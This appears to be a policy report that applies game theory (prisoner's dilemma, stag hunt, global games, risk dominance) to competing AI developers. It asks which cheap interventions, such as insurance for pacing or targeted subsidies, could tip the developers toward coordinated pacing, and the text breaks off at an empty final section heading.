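# Cheap interventions that could tip competing AI developers toward cooperation

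## How a race can have two stable outcomes

An AI race is a contest among the developers of the most capable AI systems, mostly companies and the states behind them. Each developer gains by being ahead, and all of them bear some of the danger that comes from going fast. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, reduces the race to one choice. Each developer can either pace, developing at an agreed or safe speed, or race, developing as fast as possible. In some races, widespread pacing would sustain itself once it began, and so would widespread racing. Which outcome occurs then depends largely on what the developers expect of one another, and a fairly small push can decide it. Equilibrium selection theory is the branch of game theory that studies how groups end up in one such outcome rather than another.

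The heads of two large developers described something like this predicament in January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he said. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that takes the answer from Robert Wright's newsletter, also includes a less quoted part, where he said that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be no use unless the world agreed on some minimum standards.

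On a separate panel with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good but would require coordination. Amodei replied that he preferred Hassabis's longer forecast for human-level AI and wished it were five to ten years away. When the moderator pointed out that he could just slow down, Amodei said he could not, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar speed and it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" with them. He was confident that he and Hassabis could work out the competition between their companies.

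Some later accounts of the exchange name the wrong speaker. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, a report from the same week, quoted Amodei as saying "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a game-theoretic paper on AI competition, also attributes the words to him. The World Economic Forum's machine-made transcript and a second transcript, from the newsletter A Letter a Day, both attribute them to Hassabis. The error matters because Amodei's position is narrower than a wish for a pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for slowing down instead.

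### Two games that differ in one number

An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. It can still be bad for every player, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The table gives the payoffs for one of two developers, and the same table applies to its rival. Each payoff measures how well the developer does, counting profit, safety and whatever else it cares about.

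| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 12 | 5 |

If its rival paces itself, a developer gets 12 by racing and 10 by pacing itself. If its rival races, the developer gets 5 by racing and 0 by pacing itself. Each developer therefore does better by racing, whatever it expects the other to do. The only equilibrium is for both to race, which leaves each with 5, although each would get 10 if both paced themselves. This game is called the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects, questioned separately, who each do better by confessing whatever the other does.

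Now lower the reward for racing against a rival that paces from 12 to 8, and leave everything else alone.

| Stag hunt | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 8 | 5 |

A developer still does better by racing if its rival races, but it now does better by pacing if its rival paces. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both race and one in which both pace, and both developers prefer the second. Game theorists call this a coordination game, or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone.

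A developer that races alone wins customers, but it also advances the technology to a point where an accident could ruin it along with everyone else. If the danger is large enough, it outweighs the value of the extra customers, and the developer does better by pacing together with its rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when risk is high relative to the profit from further development, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops.

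The difference between the two tables is clearest after a temporary payment. Suppose a government pays 6 to any developer that paces, for one year only. If the rival races, pacing now brings 6 and racing brings 5. If the rival paces, pacing brings 16, while racing brings 12 in the prisoner's dilemma and 8 in the stag hunt. Pacing is therefore the better choice in both games whatever the rival does, and both developers pace. When the year ends, a developer in the prisoner's dilemma can get 12 by racing instead of 10 by pacing, so it goes back to racing. The government would have to pay it slightly more than 2 every year to keep it pacing. In the stag hunt, racing would bring only 8, so the developer keeps pacing without further payment.

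That persistence can also be harmful. If two developers are both holding back, a false rumour that one has secretly begun to sprint can start a race between them. They may well keep racing after people stop believing the rumour, since neither gains by being the first to slow down.

The contrast holds for developers that choose once or consider only the current round. When the same players repeat a prisoner's dilemma with no known last round, the threat of retaliation can make cooperation an equilibrium as well, so the repeated game may have two stable outcomes even though a single round has one.

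The two games differ in what a developer would do if it felt sure that its rivals were pacing. Pacing alone has a payoff of 0 in both tables. Commentators usually call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the phrase because any lab or country that slows down alone risks defeat, and Transformer uses it because no executive will slow down unilaterally. Both observations are fair, but they fit either game.

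Hassabis's "I think so" nearly answers that question, but not quite. In both games every developer prefers "all pace" to "all race", so a developer in a prisoner's dilemma could sincerely advocate a universal pause and then cheat on it. Wright adds that the answer was easy to give, since nobody expected the other companies to agree. The Davos remarks are therefore weak evidence about which game the companies are in. The case for the stag hunt rests more on arguments about risk. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if superintelligent AI would confer a decisive military advantage, and states put survival first, then a race endangers the states in it, and they face a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt.

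### How sure a developer has to be

The stag hunt table is the running example. Nobody has measured such payoffs for real developers, so the numbers set only the order of the payoffs and their rough proportions.

Suppose a developer thinks its rival will pace with probability p. Pacing then brings 10p on average, because it pays 10 if the rival paces and nothing otherwise. Racing brings 8p + 5(1 − p), or 5 + 3p. Pacing is at least as good when 10p ≥ 5 + 3p, that is, when p is at least 5/7. This is the threshold belief, written p*, the lowest probability of a pacing rival at which pacing is a developer's best reply:

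p* = (5 − 0) / ((10 − 8) + (5 − 0)) = 5/7 ≈ 0.71

The term (5 − 0) is what a developer loses by pacing when its rival races, and (10 − 8) is what it loses by racing when its rival paces. Because the first loss is larger, a developer wants to be fairly confident that its rival will pace before it does so itself. A developer with no idea what its rival will do, which puts the chance of pacing at one half, expects 5 from pacing and 6.5 from racing. It therefore races, even though both would be better off if both paced. Game theorists call racing the risk-dominant choice.

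A developer is indifferent between pacing and racing when it thinks the other will pace with probability exactly 5/7. This gives the game a third equilibrium, in which each developer paces with probability 5/7, but it is unstable. If either comes to think the other is slightly more likely to pace, its best reply is to pace, and if slightly less likely, its best reply is to race.

With more than two developers, the threshold is a number of developers. In an example with five, each developer's payoff varies linearly with the share of the other four that pace.

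| Rivals pacing, out of four | Payoff from pacing | Payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 5.75 |
| 2 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.25 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 |

A developer gains by pacing only if at least three of its four rivals pace, and with exactly three it gains only a quarter of a point. If three of the five developers are pacing and two are racing, each racer has three pacing rivals and would gain by switching to pacing, while each pacer has only two and would gain by switching to racing. The payoffs are the same whoever moves next, but all five end up pacing if a racer switches first and racing if a pacer does.

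The straight line is a simplification, and it may make pacing look more likely to succeed than it is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most advanced firm, so a single holdout can do nearly all the damage. If AI risk works that way, a fourth developer that paces adds little safety while the fifth keeps racing, and each developer may want all four rivals to be pacing before it joins them.

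### What makes an intervention cheap

In this report, an intervention is cheap if its cost is small relative to the stakes. This can happen in four ways, all of which are possible in the example.

- The measure may change payoffs only a little. A penalty of 1 on racing lowers p* from 0.71 to 0.57, which is enough to move a developer that gives its rival a 60 per cent chance of pacing.
- It may move only a few players. If a developer in the group of five already expects two rivals to pace, a firm commitment by one more supplies the third.
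- It may promise money that it seldom has to pay. Suppose an insurer guarantees 6 to either of two developers if it paces while the other races. Pacing then beats racing in both columns, by 10 to 8 and by 6 to 5, so both pace and neither has a claim.
- It may change only what players know. If inspections raise each developer's confidence in its rival from 60 to 80 per cent, both cross the threshold with every payoff as it was.

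Cheap interventions can still be hard to arrange. Inspections cost little compared with a data centre, but they require a company to show outsiders its most secret work. The insurer's promise costs nothing only if the developers believe it and the insurer's estimate of the payoffs is roughly right. If the estimate is wrong, the insurer could end up paying a developer that slowed down while its rival raced ahead.

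### What "cooperative" means, and who objects

Cooperation here means joint restraint on speed and risk, which need not mean a halt. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes pacing as taking adequate time to align and safeguard models, with outside evaluators to confirm it, while training and technical progress continue. Aligning a model roughly means making its aims and conduct match what its developers intend. Anthropic committed on its own to one part of the plan, giving outside evaluators access like that of its employees. The parts that limit speed need other companies to join and, later, other governments. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

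Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Hassabis all endorsed the essay in principle within nine hours of its appearance on 12 September, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. A voluntary accord at the White House followed the same month. Eleven weeks after the essay, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, found no new laws and no real enforcement. Both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma can look like this, with every player on record as preferring the outcome that none has yet reached.

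In remarks quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued against restraint: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. In the example's terms, Bessent thinks p is close to zero and that pacing alone pays far less than 0. If pacing alone paid −10 instead of 0, the threshold belief would rise from 0.71 to 0.88. This argument counts against pacing first but doesn't settle whether pacing together would be better. Amodei accepts a version of it. He thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over China's.

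Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, goes further. His advice in September was to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Taken at face value, this contradicts the example's assumption that it is better for all developers to pace themselves than for all to race. Someone who holds the opposite view sees no coordination problem to solve and would regard a successful push toward pacing as harmful.

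David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, has a different complaint. As VandeHei and Allen report, he calls Amodei's legislative plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb its fixed costs and startups cannot. The payoff tables don't address this objection, since they include only the payoffs to the developers in the agreement. An agreement that gives each of them 10 might still raise prices for customers, keep new firms out, or delay a new medicine. It might also spare all of those people a catastrophe. Whether pacing is good for the world depends on how large the danger is and how well developers would use the extra time, neither of which can be worked out from a theory of equilibrium selection.

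## When pacing is an equilibrium at all

A small push, like the one-year payment in the example, can change the long-run outcome only if pacing and racing are both equilibria. The range of risks and payoffs where this holds can be called the coexistence region. If racing is the only equilibrium, developers return to it when the push ends, and if pacing is the only one, they would have reached it without help. Published models differ on whether AI developers are in the coexistence region.

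### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) identify the region where pacing is an equilibrium for two firms that care only about profit. Each firm can choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race) and change it at any moment, whereas in *Racing to Ruin*, by the same economists, a firm that stops cannot start again. Each firm also sees at once what its rival is doing. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, and the frontier is the leading firm's capability.

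A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, also rises, at a constant speed g between 0 and 1 that neither firm can affect. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits for good. The hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster strikes, stays the same or rises as the frontier gets further above the threshold. Pacing in this model means advancing at speed g, level with the threshold.

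A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Each firm's profit therefore grows at rate α − β if both race and g(α − β) if both pace, so pacing together lowers each firm's profit growth by (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that paces alone loses more growth, (1 − g)α, because its own progress slows while its rival's continues at full speed.

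Those two costs are the cutoffs for the effective hazard in the paper's main theorem. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth exactly as much to the firms as the actual hazard does.

| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

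Below the lower cutoff, joint pacing fails because either firm would gain by breaking away. The firm that breaks away sets the frontier alone, so it runs the same risk of disaster as in a joint race, and it earns at least as much whatever its rival does. When the hazard is this low, both firms prefer a joint race to joint pacing, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. Other people might not prefer the race, but their losses don't enter the firms' profits.

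Above the upper cutoff, the danger is so great that a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. The coexistence region lies between the two cutoffs and has width (1 − g)β. It exists because each firm's progress hurts the other. If β were 0, the cutoffs would coincide, and there would be no region where a small push could decide the outcome.

The principle behind the lower cutoff applies to a much wider class of profit functions. For that class, Fudenberg and Koh prove that firms can sustain permanent pacing if and only if each prefers it to a permanent race, provided the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff. The threat that any departure will start a permanent race keeps firms pacing.

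### What a lone slowdown costs

In an example with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The firms discount future profits at a rate of 3, and the hazard rises in proportion to the frontier's distance above safety, steeply enough that the effective hazard is 0.9. Per unit of current profit, racing forever from the threshold is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or 0.345, and pacing forever is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.4. Both firms would rather pace, but pacing and racing are both equilibria.

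Suppose now that the leader is level with safety and its rival is 0.1 behind. If the leader slows to speed 1/2 while the rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader's profit stays flat until then, because its own progress raises profit exactly as fast as the rival's progress lowers it. That interval is worth 0.1504 to the leader. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race too, now without its lead, and the remainder is worth 0.1892. If the rival instead joins it in pacing, the remainder is worth 0.2195.

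| Leader's choice | Rival keeps racing | Rival paces once level |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down now | 0.3396 | 0.3699 |
| Race | 0.3448 | 0.3448 |

Slowing down does worse than racing against a rival that always races, by 0.3396 to 0.3448, because the leader uses up its lead on a brief safe interval and then ends up in the same race. If the rival will slow down too, slowing down beats racing by about five times that margin. On these numbers, the leader does better to slow down if it thinks the chance of its rival joining is more than about 17 per cent.

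That threshold is far below the 0.71 of the running example because this leader can see the response and immediately reverse its slowdown. The threshold also depends heavily on the size of the lead. With a lead of 0.2 instead of 0.1, the leader would need 48 per cent confidence. With a lead of more than about 0.29, it would do better to race than to slow down immediately, even if its rival were certain to join it. These results assume that firms see one another's speed without delay, which real developers do not.

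### What moves the boundaries

Faster progress in safety favours pacing. Suppose for simplicity that the hazard is 0.9 anywhere above the threshold, and keep α = 2 and β = 1. Racing and pacing are then both equilibria when g, the rate of safety progress, is between 0.1 and 0.55. Below that range only racing is an equilibrium, and above it only pacing is. Funding safety research is hardly a nudge, but it could raise g into the range where nudges can move developers from racing to pacing.

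A higher hazard also favors pacing, so a more dangerous technology is, oddly, easier to restrain. Patience helps too if the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, because a patient firm gives more weight to the later, worse part of a race. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, patience doesn't change the boundaries.

If the hazard rises linearly with distance and the slope is shallow enough, racing remains an equilibrium no matter how close faster safety progress brings g to 1. This is because developers gain little from racing when the frontier barely outruns safety, but they also take on little risk.

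Whether pacing is an equilibrium also depends on the starting point. Capabilities already above the threshold keep generating risk during a pause, so if safety is far behind, the firms face a long and dangerous wait for it to catch up. Beyond a certain gap they do better to race, and they race even under the strategy that leads to pacing when the gap is smaller. Developers could therefore have payoffs inside the coexistence region and still be too far above the threshold for pacing to hold. There is no agreed measure of how far above such a threshold current systems are, or of g.

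The lower cutoff is high for firms that count only profit. If profits grow 30 percentage points a year faster when firms race together than when they pace together, pacing becomes an equilibrium only when the effective hazard reaches 0.3 a year, or roughly a 26 per cent chance of ruin every year. The hazard can be much lower for a developer that counts a catastrophe as worse than the end of its own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that any concern for wider losses makes pacing easier to support.

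### Earlier models of the race

Formal work on AI races began with a model that has no coexistence region. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models n teams, each with a random capability between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, and a disaster follows with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing, from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

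Suppose no team knows any capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The same cut adds ε/n to its chance of causing a disaster. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if that number is above 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and run an even chance of disaster, while five teams run a chance of 80 per cent. Halving the enmity between the two teams removes the danger entirely.

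Each set of numbers gives a single equilibrium, in which all teams choose alike, so there is no second equilibrium to tip them into. A measure that reduces enmity or merges teams moves safety by degrees, and safety returns to its old level if the measure lapses. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the chance of disaster in the two-team example rises from one half to two thirds when the teams know each other's capabilities, because teams that know they are close take less care over safety. That result assumes the teams learn about capabilities before making a single, final choice, so it doesn't carry over directly to developers that can watch one another's speed and respond.

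*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers that choose only between safe and unsafe conduct and tend to copy whoever is doing best. Safe developers move at speed 1, while unsafe ones move at a higher speed s but with probability p suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. When the final prize is large and close, it far outweighs every other payoff, and an unsafe developer always reaches it before a safe one.

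When p exceeds 1 − 1/s, all developers do better if all are safe, but copying leads them to safety only when p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). If the speed s is 1.5, the "dilemma zone" between these thresholds runs from 33 to 78 per cent. Han and colleagues recommend regulation inside the zone. They advise against it below the zone, where speed benefits everyone in the model, and see no need for it above.

Under their payoffs, the dilemma zone contains two different games. A developer facing a safe rival does better by being safe only if p exceeds 1 − 1/(2s), or 67 per cent in the example. From 33 to 67 per cent the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and regulators would have to maintain pressure for as long as the race lasted. From 67 to 78 per cent it is a stag hunt in which racing is risk-dominant, so temporary pressure could have a lasting effect. This difference affects the cost of regulation, but the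 dilemma zone groups the two games together. The zone also widens when more than two developers compete, because one unsafe developer can take the prize from all the others.

### The case that racing dominates

Opponents of restraint often accept that a joint slowdown would be safer but argue that it could not hold. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in the 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*, predicted that any arms-control equilibrium near superintelligence would be "extremely unstable", since a lag of a few months might become permanent. Hunter Ash, a commentator hostile to AI safety arguments, argues that a state can build nuclear weapons without using them, but building a superintelligence already means using it, so a state that has held back has nothing to retaliate with. Ash thinks restraint would make sense only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's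 Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, quotes both at length to answer them.

High risk may not help either. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, starts from the fact that the United States and China are speeding up their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could be catastrophic. If a catastrophe would ruin both states whoever caused it, a state cannot escape it by waiting. The ruin would be the same whether the state raced or waited, so only the prize for winning affects its choice.

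The same reasoning applies to companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The more firms there are, the larger the share they devote to speed. Past a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they race, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

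*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a similar race among three laboratories. Each chooses a fixed share of its computing power for making models stronger, and finishing earlier improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. If they race, they get through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4 per cent. If one laboratory slows to the common rule's speed by itself, the others slow only part of the way. Gan expects no slowing from the White House accord of September 2026, because it provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

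These are illustrations, not measurements. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the model's laboratories would race at the assumed speed. The exercise indicates how strong the pull of the prize must be if laboratories race despite such a risk, but it can't establish that the pull is that strong.

Tan's cancellation holds only if the rival builds anyway, and in that case it gives the same answer as the stag hunt table. If the rival will hold back as long as the first state does, the catastrophe appears only on the side of the comparison where the first state builds, so it doesn't cancel. The remaining dispute is whether a developer would race against a rival it knew to be pacing.

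*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* answers with a short calculation. Let winning be worth W and disaster cost D, let q be the chance that the winner loses control of its AI, and let nothing change if neither side builds. Building against a rival that holds back is worth it only if (1 − q)W is greater than qD, that is, if

q < W/(W + D).

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the risk of disaster reaches 10 per cent. If it is ninety-nine times as bad, a risk of 1 per cent is enough. Ash's figure of 50 per cent is right only if disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good. How bad it would be to lose to a rival dominates most public argument, but it isn't in the formula. Like Bessent's argument about China, it raises the threshold belief but can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

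In a comment, a reader identified what may be the post's weakest point. Someone in power who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might value winning almost as much as they dread disaster, and for that person the threshold is near one half.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the policy research organisation RAND, is closer to this position than its title suggests. In the study, two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. Acceleration is more likely when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the risk exceeds the advantage, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation between them becomes more stable.

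### Where the boundaries fall between states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the dispute in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. They ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would suit two self-interested states, each of which either pauses or races. The chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. In a catastrophe each state loses C, measured against a value of 1 for winning safely. The model also includes the gap in capability between the states, the share of the benefits that goes only to the winner, and the uncertainty about what it takes to build the technology.

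For two equally capable states, with little uncertainty and a winner who takes everything, the formulas make racing the only equilibrium when C is below about 1.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since both states would prefer a joint pause. Between 1.6 and 8.9, racing and pausing are both equilibria. Above 8.9, a state pauses whatever its rival does. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the benefits, the range where racing and pausing are both equilibria is about 0.8 to 5.9, so sharing the prize makes a pause possible at a lower level of fear.

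A gap in capability creates a fourth case. Suppose one state would win an even race 88 per cent of the time. For C between about 1.4 and 3.6, that state pauses whatever the other does, while the weaker state races for its small chance of overtaking. Assurances between the two would achieve nothing, and only the weaker state's incentives need to change.

Roussel and colleagues conclude that a stable moratorium may be closer than people assume, because perceived danger has risen since 2023. They cite open letters, opinion polls, summits and new safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but not that any government puts C above 1.6. Several of the institutions also predate the policy changes of the past two years. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

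### Developers may disagree about the game

The models measure danger in different units, so the figures in each row make sense only for that row.

| Model and measure | Racing only | Both | Pacing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh: effective hazard, with α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 | Below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | Above 1 |
| Han and colleagues: chance of a setback, with unsafe speed 1.5 | Below 67% | Above 67% | At certainty |
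| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*: chance of losing control, with disaster nine times as bad as winning is good | Below 10% | Above 10% | At certainty |
| Roussel and colleagues: cost of catastrophe, for equal rivals and a winner who takes everything | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |

A developer belongs in the left column if it thinks catastrophe is unlikely or little worse than losing, or if it values the prize enormously. It belongs in the middle column if it fears catastrophe enough to hold back alongside others but not alone, and in the right column if it would hold back even while its rivals raced. The current race is evidence that the leading companies, at least, don't belong in the right column. It doesn't show which of the other two they belong in, because developers in either may race.

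Developers' stated beliefs give some indication of whether pacing is an equilibrium. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have each put the probability of a disaster of this kind at 10 per cent or more, while Sam Altman has said only that it is "not zero" and Demis Hassabis that it is "definitely non-zero". If Amodei and Musk also think disaster is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, the paper's model places them in the coexistence region. A company that saw the same risk only as a threat to its profits might well fall outside that region. Agreement about the probability doesn't settle the matter either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind a rival.

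One developer with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of the running example can be enough to keep everyone racing. It races whatever its rival does, and a rival with the stag hunt payoffs will race too if it knows this. If the first developer were instead frightened enough to pace unconditionally, the second would pace too.

Suspicion can have the same effect as real disagreement. If the stag hunt developer thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival sees a prisoner's dilemma, it can put the chance that its rival will pace at no more than 60 per cent. That is below its threshold of 71 per cent, so it races. Its rival may reason the same way, so two developers that both want to pace together can end up racing because each suspects the other of taking the danger lightly. Better information about each other's beliefs could allow them to pace, provided the suspicion is wrong.

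## Small changes in payoffs

When pacing and racing are both equilibria, a payment or penalty can work just by lowering the threshold belief, p*. Economists have worked out how far p* has to fall and whom to pay, and have tested some of these results on paid volunteers.

### Comparing two losses

In 1988 the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed comparing two equilibria by how much a player loses by departing from each one alone. In the running example, a developer loses 5 by pacing while the other races and 2 by racing while the other paces. Racing is therefore risk-dominant, because departing from it loses more. To cover players with different payoffs, the rule compares the products of the two players' losses, which are 25 for racing and 4 for pacing in this example.

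In a game where both players have the same payoffs, pacing is risk-dominant when p* is below one half. A policy can lower p* by reducing the loss from pacing alone or by increasing the loss from racing alone. Each measure below lowers p* from 0.71 to 0.43, which makes pacing risk-dominant.

| Measure | Amount | If both pace | If only one paces | If both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insure a developer that paces alone | 3.5 | No payment | Pacer receives 3.5 | No payment |
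| Fine a developer that races alone | 4.67 | No payment | Racer pays 4.67 | No payment |
| Pay every developer that paces | 2 | Each receives 2 | Pacer receives 2 | No payment |
| Fine every developer that races | 2 | No payment | Racer pays 2 | Each pays 2 |

The insurance costs nothing once both developers pace. The general subsidy is a smaller amount, but it costs 4 a year for as long as it lasts. The fine on a lone racer also costs nothing when both pace, but it has to be larger than the insurance to reach the same p*, and no such fine can make pacing the better reply to a rival that races. The fine also requires authority over the developer that doesn't want to pace, which may be in another country, whereas an insurer needs contracts only with those that want to pace.

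A promise of 3.5 is also safer than the guarantee of 6 that made pacing the better choice whatever the rival did. The difference matters if the insurer has misjudged the game and the developers actually face the prisoner's dilemma, where racing against a pacer brings 12. With a guarantee of 6, a developer does best to pace if its rival races (6 rather than 5) and to race if its rival paces (12 rather than 10). The stable outcome is one pacer and one racer, and the insurer pays 6 every year while the racer pulls ahead. With a promise of 3.5, both developers race and the insurer pays nothing.

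### Why a little doubt favours the safer bet

The smaller promise leaves both equilibria in place, so it works only if developers tend to make the risk-dominant choice. The main theoretical argument for expecting this comes from global games, which are models in which each player is slightly unsure of the payoffs and has private information about them.

Suppose pacing is worth x more than in the table, whatever the rival does, and that x is larger for more dangerous technology. If x is above 5, pacing is better even against a racer. If x is below −2, racing is better even against a pacer. Between those values there are two equilibria. Each developer estimates x with a small error, and neither can see the other's estimate.

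A developer whose estimate is exactly 5 knows that its rival's estimate is as likely to be higher as lower, and that a rival with a higher estimate will certainly pace. So there is at least an even chance that the rival paces. Pacing gains the developer 7 if the rival paces and loses it nothing if the rival races, so it paces, and it would do the same with an estimate slightly below 5. Its rival can work this out, which makes pacing worthwhile at a slightly lower estimate again. This step can be repeated until the estimate reaches 1.5, where an even chance of gaining 3.5 balances an even chance of losing 3.5. The same reasoning, working upward from −2, leads every developer with an estimate below 1.5 to race.

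In the running example x is 0, which is below the cutoff of 1.5, so both developers race. Insuring a lone pacer for 3.5 lowers the cutoff to −0.25, so both pace.

No matter how small the errors are, each developer remains unsure whether the rival's estimate is just above or just below the cutoff, even when both know x almost exactly. For games with two players and two choices, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) proved in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* that this reasoning forces players into the risk-dominant choice as the errors vanish. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe that choice as roughly the best response to a uniform belief, which treats every possibility as equally likely.

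The uniform belief extends the rule to larger groups. In the example with five developers, a developer that thinks 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 pacing rivals equally likely expects a payoff of 5 from pacing and 6.5 from racing. If an insurer pays a pacer 3.5 times the share of its rivals that race, the expected payoff from pacing rises to 6.75, which is more than racing offers. A developer then needs only two of its four rivals to pace, rather than three, for pacing to be the better choice.

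The argument depends on developers' private estimates being precise compared with what they all know publicly. If a published evaluation gave them all the same figure for x, and they trusted it more than their own estimates, the chain of reasoning could not start and both equilibria would return. The argument also assumes that developers choose only once. Models in which players choose repeatedly, and occasionally at random, also select the risk-dominant equilibrium, but for a different reason.

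### Whom to pay

When developers differ, the same amount of money has more effect if it goes to some of them than to others. *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?* (Sákovics and Steiner, 2012) starts with a project that succeeds only if two players both invest. Each player's threshold belief is its cost divided by its benefit from success, and investing is risk-dominant when the two thresholds sum to at most 1.

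Suppose pacing costs each of two developers 9, and joint pacing is worth 20 to the first and 10 to the second. Their thresholds are 0.45 and 0.9, which add up to 1.35. A policymaker can bring the sum down to 1 by paying the first developer 7 or the second 3.5. Making pacing the better choice for either developer regardless of what the other does would cost 9. It is cheapest to pay the developer that benefits less from joint pacing, because the other responds strongly once its partner looks more likely to pace.

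Sákovics and Steiner find that, in a large population, subsidies should go to players whose choices strongly affect others but who are fairly insensitive to what others do. They give the example of shopping mall developers, who offer large rent discounts to department stores because these stores draw customers for the smaller shops but depend little on them in return. A player's cost of investing doesn't affect its priority for a subsidy, so the player closest to investing anyway isn't necessarily the best one to subsidize.

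For AI, the rule favours paying a developer that the others fear and that is not very worried about catastrophe. A company that already dreads a disaster is a poor target, since it will pace once the others do. Paying the unworried would be awkward to defend, and it would give every company a reason to seem unworried. The large-population result also assumes that each player is small, which the leading developers are not, so the two-player version is probably the better guide.

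In *Unraveling Coordination Problems*, Heijmans (2023) recommends paying every player a little instead. In this model, too, if everyone knows about the payments, paying one player makes the others more willing to take part, which in turn makes the first more willing. If success is worth 10 to each of two players and taking part costs each of them 6, paying each of them 1 is enough to get both to take part. Without the global-games reasoning, a policymaker would have to pay one of them the full 6 to be sure of this.

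The two recommendations differ because they make different assumptions about what the policymaker knows. Sákovics and Steiner assume the policymaker already knows which outcome to aim for. Heijmans assumes the policymaker must announce the payments before learning which outcome is best, so an overly generous subsidy could push everyone into the wrong one. On AI, governments are closer to the second position, because informed people still disagree about whether pacing is desirable at all.

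### Whether people follow the rule

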